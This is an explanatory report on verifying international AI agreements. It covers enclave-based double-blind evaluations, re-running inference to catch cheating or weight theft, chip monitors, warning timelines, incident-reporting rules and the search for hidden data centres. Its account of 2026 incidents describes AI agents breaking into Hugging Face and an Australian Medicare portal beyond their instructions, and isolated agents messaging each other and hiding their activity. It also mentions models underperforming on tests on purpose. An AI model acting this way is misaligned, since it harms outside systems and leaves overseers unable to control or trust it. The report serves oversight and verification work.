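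Trask, Messing and colleagues explain how outsiders can rely on such a machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip then signs the fingerprints to produce an attestation. Each party sends in data only after checking the signature, making sure the attestation is fresh, and comparing the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. The fingerprints are informative only if the software is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly.

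Imagine a rule that a model must give usable help on fewer than 5 per cent of an evaluator's questions about chemical weapons. The developer won't hand over the weights. The evaluator won't hand over its 200 questions, because the developer could train the model to refuse exactly those. They could proceed like this:

1. They agree on a grading program, and that the only output will be the number of questions on which the model gave usable help.
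2. One of them rents an enclave, and both check its attestation.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Both approve the code. The enclave runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and releases the number, which is 6.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory keys.

The developer and the evaluator both learn that the model failed on 3 per cent of the questions, without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights.

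The developer may also want to hide the code that runs the model, but the evaluator would then worry that the hidden code could leak the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the hidden parts call only functions from an approved public list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The evaluator still doesn't know whether the tested model is the one customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making sure that the same code and weights run in the enclave during the evaluation and in deployment. Readers of the result can't see the questions either, so they have to trust that the evaluator chose good ones.

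An attacker who extracted a chip's secrets could forge attestations. The manufacturer and the cloud provider could collude, and a flaw in any layer of software could leak data. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of a system in which Meta processes users' encrypted messages inside enclaves. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, and Meta has patched them all. The UN Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. The technology may be secure enough for use between a company and an evaluator but not between rival governments.

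### What the pilots have shown

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 chip for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

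Neither side risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the Institute's confidential tests. Each side also supplied a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the evaluation without seeing the original. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave, on Microsoft's cloud, then ran it and sent the result to the researcher who had started the process.

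Agreeing on and completing the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the evaluation and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Human steps took up most of the time, but a test with five rows of data shows little about computing time at realistic scale. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

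OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The group attempted that in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind. AVERI tested the model with reserved questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. No model had processed those questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

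Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues qualifies this claim. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace with public components, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders also cannot independently rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

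Google was therefore the inspected party, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a pilot, but a suspicious government probably would not. The technical report contains no test scores, so it is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. Its figure for how much encryption slows computing, less than 5 per cent, comes from NVIDIA and was not measured in the pilot.

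The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

An enclave evaluation covers one model that somebody chose to submit. To check what a whole data centre has been doing, a verifier can ask the operator for a record of its computations, pick some entries at random and re-run them with the recorded programs and data. The verifier then compares the new results with the recorded ones to learn whether the recorded results are genuine. The programs, data and results stay secret if the re-run takes place somewhere neither side can copy them.

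A fairly small sample can be enough. If a share q of the entries is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of entries are false, a verifier who re-runs 300 entries has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. The chance drops to 26 per cent if only 0.1 per cent are false. Both figures assume that the verifier recognises a false entry when re-running it.

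That assumption is a problem in AI, because honest computations often don't repeat exactly. Chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result, and that order may depend on how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that put the same input through the same model 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

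Their own method tolerates these differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, the software adds random numbers, and the token with the highest total is chosen by the software. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them, work out which token should have won, and measure how far the reported token fell short:

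shortfall = total for the verifier's token − total for the reported token

The shortfall is zero when the two agree, which happened for more than 98 per cent of tokens. The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this could expose a provider that secretly stored a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save money. After 300 tokens, the method rated a randomly chosen batch from a 4-bit version as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest batch over 99.9 per cent of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For example, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers when honest providers could use different types of chip.

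The provider does no extra computing. The verifier has to run the model again, but checking a finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating it. A second version of the method needs only two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed records of the model's internal state, and those records cannot prove that the model generated the text.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would be better. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it, so nobody would have to re-run the computation. But producing one takes far too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues quote figures for a fairly small model which imply that proving one 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

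Re-running can also help to protect the weights. An attacker who controls a company's servers could hide pieces of the model in ordinary-looking answers and reassemble them outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate, isolated server that checks whether answers are what the model should have produced. For a model with 30 billion weights, they estimate that their detector would slow the theft at least 200-fold, from about a day to more than 200 days in their example. They give the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the main text. A service with millions of users could manage the number of alarms at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

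A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), deals with false alarms more rigorously. Its test can run after every answer, indefinitely, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance. The tradeoff is that the test failed to detect some very slow leaks within 250 answers. Such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model, but they could still expose a small secret such as a password.

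All three experiments concern inference. Training is harder to check because a cheater could design code and data that pass a partial re-run while hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues list how to test for this as an unsolved problem.

### Neutral data centres

Re-running needs the real model and data, so it has to happen somewhere both sides trust. The inspected party won't send its weights to the verifier's building, and the verifier can't rely on a machine that the inspected party controls. The UN Board suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together.

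The inspected party would bring its models and records to a computing centre, where the verifier would learn only the results of checks that both had approved. Guards and joint control of the centre would keep the rest secret, so the parties would depend less on encryption inside the chips. The centre could be small because it would re-run only a sample of the computations. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend building small trusted clusters as an early step.

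Joint guards do not protect against equipment that was compromised before it arrived. One side might supply chips with a hidden transmitter or a backdoor, or recruit a technician. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The inspected party also has to send its most valuable files off-site, which some governments may refuse to do however well the files are guarded.

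### Monitors fitted to existing chips

Even perfect re-runs would verify only the declared work. To detect undeclared work, a verifier can measure how heavily the chips are used and compare the total with what was declared. The UN Board's power meters and traffic monitors would show when the chips were busy and how much data they exchanged, but not what they computed.

The weakness of this accounting is its margin of error. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and the power readings match the declared work to within 5 per cent. Up to 5,000 chips' worth of work could be unexplained, which is enough for a large-scale violation. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a computation should draw. An operator could also claim that its declared work runs less efficiently than it does, and use the spare capacity for other work.

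Recognising the type of work from power readings alone is even harder, at least when a state is trying to disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code to record what honest workloads look like, but that access reveals the code to the verifier.

The same report favours a physical limit on data traffic. Chips training a large model together need a lot of bandwidth because they constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while answering users' questions requires very little. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers but not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but would never see any code.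 The limit would fail if developers learned to train models with much less communication, as some researchers expect.

Network taps, which intercept the data itself, would reveal far more than traffic meters, including the programs the chips run. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the taps and that the taps analyse the data confidentially. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Another proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

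### Verification built into future chips

A chip designed for verification could observe the computation directly. It could log its own activity for confidential analysis. The UN Board also imagines chips that could attest to any property of a computation without revealing the rest. Such a chip might, for example, confirm that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit and used no data from a forbidden list, while keeping the weights and training method secret. Some designs would also report the chip's location, which matters mainly for detecting diversion. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method.

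The verifier would have to trust whoever made the chip. A government might have to rely on hardware from a rival's supplier and could reasonably fear a backdoor. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches a published design, but list this as an open problem. Tampering after delivery is another risk, because anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could forge its attestations. Existing chips would also remain in use, and the UN Board expects that developing such features and installing them in enough of the world's computing power will take a few years.

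### Why experts disagree about hardware

The UN Board found no consensus on whether hardware could support verification between states. The most optimistic experts estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

The Board doesn't explain the gap, but the challenges it lists suggest that much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the opponent. A company that wants to mislead an auditor has to defeat security features that are already on the market. A state can open chips in a laboratory, interfere with their manufacture or intercept them on the way to a data centre. Whether someone finds hardware verification plausible depends on whether they think inspectors can audit the whole supply chain or that a capable state can always hide at least one backdoor.

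Experts may also have different devices in mind. A sealed power meter is a modest engineering project, whereas a chip that can prove any fact about its computations, even to an enemy who has taken it apart, has never been built. The optimists' two-year estimate would have to cover production at scale, while the similar estimate for a secure processor covers only design and testing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a hopeful conclusion partly because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. They could already count chips, install cameras and examine cables. But between rivals, the inspected state may be afraid to give that access, so weaker verification hardware makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off more severe.

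## How verification gives early warning

Even an inspector with full access can arrive too late. This matters less when the purpose is trust, because people who want to know whether a developer kept its word last year can still learn it from a finding made this year. A warning is useful only if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time from the first step to the harm

Suppose a developer starts training a model that could do serious damage 60 days later. Monitoring detects the training run on day 20, analysts need 15 days to establish what it is, and the regulator needs 10 days to stop it. The regulator then stops it on day 45, with 15 days to spare. If the regulator has to go to court and needs 30 days instead of 10, it acts on day 65, five days too late. Governments can therefore gain time by deciding in advance how they will respond to an alarm, which is probably cheaper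 than building better sensors.

### How the IAEA puts numbers on a timely warning

The IAEA starts with what it calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for material lost in processing.

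The next number is the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with harmless substitutes, and finished the non-nuclear parts. The IAEA based its traditional goals for detecting a diversion on these times.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
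|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Every goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion time in its row. A state that removed plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have the bomb parts ready almost three weeks before the next one. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. That guidance is too lenient under the condition above because it leaves no time to confirm the diversion or respond to it.

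The gap is smaller in practice. Conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, and few states would have rehearsed every step. The guidance allows longer detection times in states where the IAEA has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist. This is reasonable because a state without a secret plant has nowhere to convert the material it diverts.

A state could also take a significant quantity of nuclear material a little at a time. The IAEA uses interim inspections to look for a sudden removal, but it may notice a slow one only by comparing a whole period's accounts with the material present.

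### The same calculation for a training run

For AI, the size of a training run could take the place of kilograms, and its duration could take the place of conversion time. California law counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about the speed of NVIDIA's H100), and runs them at 40 per cent of that peak. Then

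10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If confirmation and response together take 15 days, the latest useful day for detection depends heavily on the number of chips.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Latest useful detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | Day 274 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | Day 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | Before the run starts |

Monthly inspections would give ample warning of the run on 10,000 chips, but the run on 100,000 chips might finish before the next inspection. With a million chips, the warning has to come from something that precedes training, such as notice from the developer, the purchase of the chips, or construction visible in satellite images.

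The end of training is only a proxy for when harm occurs. A developer may keep a finished model for months before releasing it, which leaves more time to act. But it may also use an unreleased model internally, which is how the best-known incidents of 2026 happened.

A developer could try to stay under a compute threshold by dividing training into stages, much as a state might divert material a little at a time. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 guard against this by counting cumulative compute. California's total explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

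### Why a compute threshold is a poor sign of danger

The compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, which hardly changes from one decade to the next. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only an eighth as much in two years, and a verifier watching for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss its training run. A developer with 100,000 chips could then train the model in under four days, and one with 10,000 chips could do so in 36 days.

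Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model capable in use. A company can let the same model reason for longer, connect it to tools, or run hundreds of copies together. It can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability using much less compute.

The threshold also covers some very large models that pose little danger, and there will be more of them as computing gets cheaper. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones.

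A threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first. The EU treats its threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less risky than its training compute suggests, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

### Notice before training and tests during it

A developer can give the earliest warning by announcing a large run before it begins. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The second condition makes the notice timely. Without it, a run on 100,000 chips, which passes 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days, could reach nearly six times that amount before notice was due. Developers usually know the approximate size of a run before it starts, because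 they reserve chips well ahead.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report both planned and current training of the largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 does not require notice before training.

A verifier can check a developer's notice of a planned training run against chip purchases or a data centre's power use, but has nothing to check if the developer doesn't give notice. Even an accurate notice includes the size of the planned run but little information about what the model will be able to do.

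Tests during training measure the danger more directly. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can test each one for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to run lighter tests at points they can define by time, compute or stage of development.

The interval between tests limits how early a warning can come. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips tests its model each time the compute used has quadrupled. After a test at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the next one comes at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 days later. A dangerous ability that appeared the day after the first of these tests could go unnoticed for three weeks. Testing at every doubling would reduce the longest gap in the run to about two weeks.

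Developers can gain more time by setting the alarm threshold below the level of capability they fear. If they fear a model that gives expert help with weapons, they could raise the alarm when a model performs like a competent student. How much time this gives them depends on how fast the model improves, which is hard to predict. Someone also has to recognise that the model has crossed the threshold, as METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have done. This would be even harder to notice if the model deliberately underperformed on tests.

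### Duties to report incidents

An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but it can still give early warning if a small failure precedes a larger one of the same kind. Several rules require developers of the most capable models to report incidents.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
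| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for signatories | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| | | Deaths | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
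| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The fixed deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so they limit how long a company can delay its report once it knows, but not how long it can take to find out. The reports go to public authorities, and none of these provisions requires the developer to tell the victim.

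California's definition is fairly narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of model weights. A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it. California also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give some warning before a model is released.

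### How late the warnings came in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. To stop the attack partway, someone would have had to detect it, confirm it and respond within three days.

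METR published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents had also tried to conceal their activity. An investigation like METR's helps with early warning by showing developers what to look for next time, though it is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

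OpenAI took far longer to notice an earlier breach in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its agents got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, to research medical spending. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware (*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

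ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to send its email, which went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

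OpenAI first told anyone in the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened. The agency took five more days to read the email, check the claim and act on it, so the portal closed 89 days after the breach. The news then moved slowly through the rest of the government. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September.

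Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to understand the breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. The same report dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. An inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach themselves.

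Stricter reporting deadlines would have helped only a little. Under the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have reported by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward by 26 days. Either report would still have come about two months after the breach, because OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover it. Faster detection would require developers to examine their agents' activity while it is happening or soon afterwards.

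Detecting the Medicare breach sooner might have mattered beyond Australia, because the attack on Hugging Face came 23 days later. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week or two, it would have known before the July test that its agents could break into outside systems without being asked to. No one can say whether the company would then have changed the test.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to news reports quoted in the Australian documents, it promised to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises only a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. Delaying publication is reasonable, because other attackers could exploit a weakness that the victim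 has not yet repaired, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

### Why most alarms may be false

The mailbox that received OpenAI's email also received hoaxes, according to the Australian minister responsible, and staff checked it once a day. Any warning system has a similar problem with false alarms when real dangers are rare.

Suppose a verifier screens 10,000 large computing jobs a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. The screening flags 90 per cent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore produces 9 genuine alarms and about 500 false ones. Bayes' rule, with p now the share of jobs that are dangerous, gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

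pd / [pd + (1 − p)f] = (0.001 × 0.9) / [(0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0.05)] ≈ 1.8 per cent

If one job in five were dangerous, about 82 per cent of alarms from the same screening would be genuine.

False alarms also cause delays. The verifier in this example gets about ten alarms a week. If its staff can investigate only five, they will have a backlog of about 250 after a year, and a new alarm will wait almost another year for attention. The warning would then come too late to meet the timing condition, even if detection were instant.

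A second signal helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. Suppose each further signal is as accurate as the first, and the verifier investigates only when all of them agree.

| Signals that must agree | Dangerous jobs flagged, out of 10 | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | About 500 | 2 per cent |
| Two | About 8 | About 25 | 24 per cent |
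| Three | About 7 | About 1 | 85 per cent |

With two signals, the verifier gets fewer than one alarm a week and can investigate each one as it comes in. It also misses about two dangerous jobs a year instead of one, and it may have to wait for the slower signal.

Independent signals are hard to find. A power meter and a heat sensor both react when chips are busy, so a harmless but heavy job can set off both. If half of the first signal's false alarms always set off the second signal too, about 260 false alarms remain and only 3 per cent of alarms are genuine. An employee's report would be a better signal to pair with the power meter, because the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

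The verifier can match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one signal, it could ask the operator for an explanation and its logs, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could reserve disruptive measures, such as halting a training run, for cases that a second signal supports. If a danger develops within hours, though, waiting for the second signal may take too long, and the verifier would have to act on the first and accept more false alarms.

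### The US-China incident channel

False alarms are especially dangerous between rival governments. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt message from Washington could prevent that.

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

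Both governments announced the channel after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, both of which include a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House statement uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese statement uses AI.

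The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the two sides would use talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems, and to share methods for testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się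 w sprawie AI*. As of December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Each government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so the government would often depend on what companies chose to tell it. If the breached portal had been Chinese, even a perfect channel could not have carried a warning until OpenAI discovered the breach.

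The governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many trivial notices that important ones are overlooked, but a high one would leave out small failures that are early signs of larger ones.

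A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. The victim could partly check this claim against its own records of the intrusion. But it would have no comparable evidence about an incident inside a foreign developer's laboratory, so it would have to rely on the other government's account.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body rather than a hotline alone. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain these talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit. Agreeing on definitions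 in advance would save time in an emergency, because officials would not have to argue about whether an event counts as an incident before discussing how to respond.

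## How undeclared data centres and projects could be found

A government can report incidents only from laboratories it knows about, and inspectors can visit only sites that somebody has declared or found. Suppose a state owns a million AI chips and declares 900,000 of them. Inspectors count those chips, re-run a sample of their computations and find every entry in the declaration accurate. The other 100,000 chips are in an undeclared building. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

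Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors had visited declared nuclear sites for years before the 1991 Gulf War exposed a weapons programme that the country had never declared. Baker and colleagues give an AI verifier two corresponding tasks: checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing.

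Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors know where to look. To check completeness, they have to search a whole country for something that may not exist, and finding nothing doesn't quite prove that nothing is there. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that these deal mostly with controlling chips at known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

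### How large a hidden site would be

In March 2025 Colossus, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 hidden chips would need about 150 MW and 10,000 would need about 15 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also calculate that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 150 MW, of which the chips themselves draw about 70 MW and the rest of the servers and the network draw the remainder.

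Other industries use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. The hidden site with 100,000 chips would need twice the power of the average mine, and the one with 10,000 chips only a fifth. The table combines the power figures from Colossus with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the cooling equipment at each size.

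| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment or loads are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Very large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Large cryptocurrency mines, other data centres |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | Smaller mines, other data centres, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
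| 100 | 0.15 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Many commercial buildings |

Newer chips do more computing for the same power, so the power use that could reveal a hidden data centre is shrinking. *Google Omaha*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Google's Nebraska site has as much compute as 199,000 H100 chips, with 237 MW for the computing equipment, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, a hidden cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would need about 44 MW plus cooling, which is probably less than the average cryptocurrency mine uses.

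### What outsiders can observe

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* describes five methods that need little or no access to the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data analysis, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three others need the state's permission, because inspectors have to enter data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The remaining two need rules about chip design. The first five can usually raise only a suspicion, which inspectors then have to check on site.

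In satellite images, a data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or chillers of a size rarely seen on such a small building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 per cent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

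Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW. They base this on one test, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that one study is not enough to establish the smallest site that satellites can find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to hide one, they cannot rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

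The 10 MW limit will also cover less over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing that needs 15 MW today would need less than 6 MW in two years.

Thermal images could reveal camouflaged data centres, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason, but warns that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues calculated that in most open coastal waters, a large data centre on the seabed would warm the surface by less than its temperature varies naturally. Many thermal satellites also produce coarse images, and cloud blocks their view.

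Sound is slightly more useful, because electrical transformers hum. But Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum, which would usually put it inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies.

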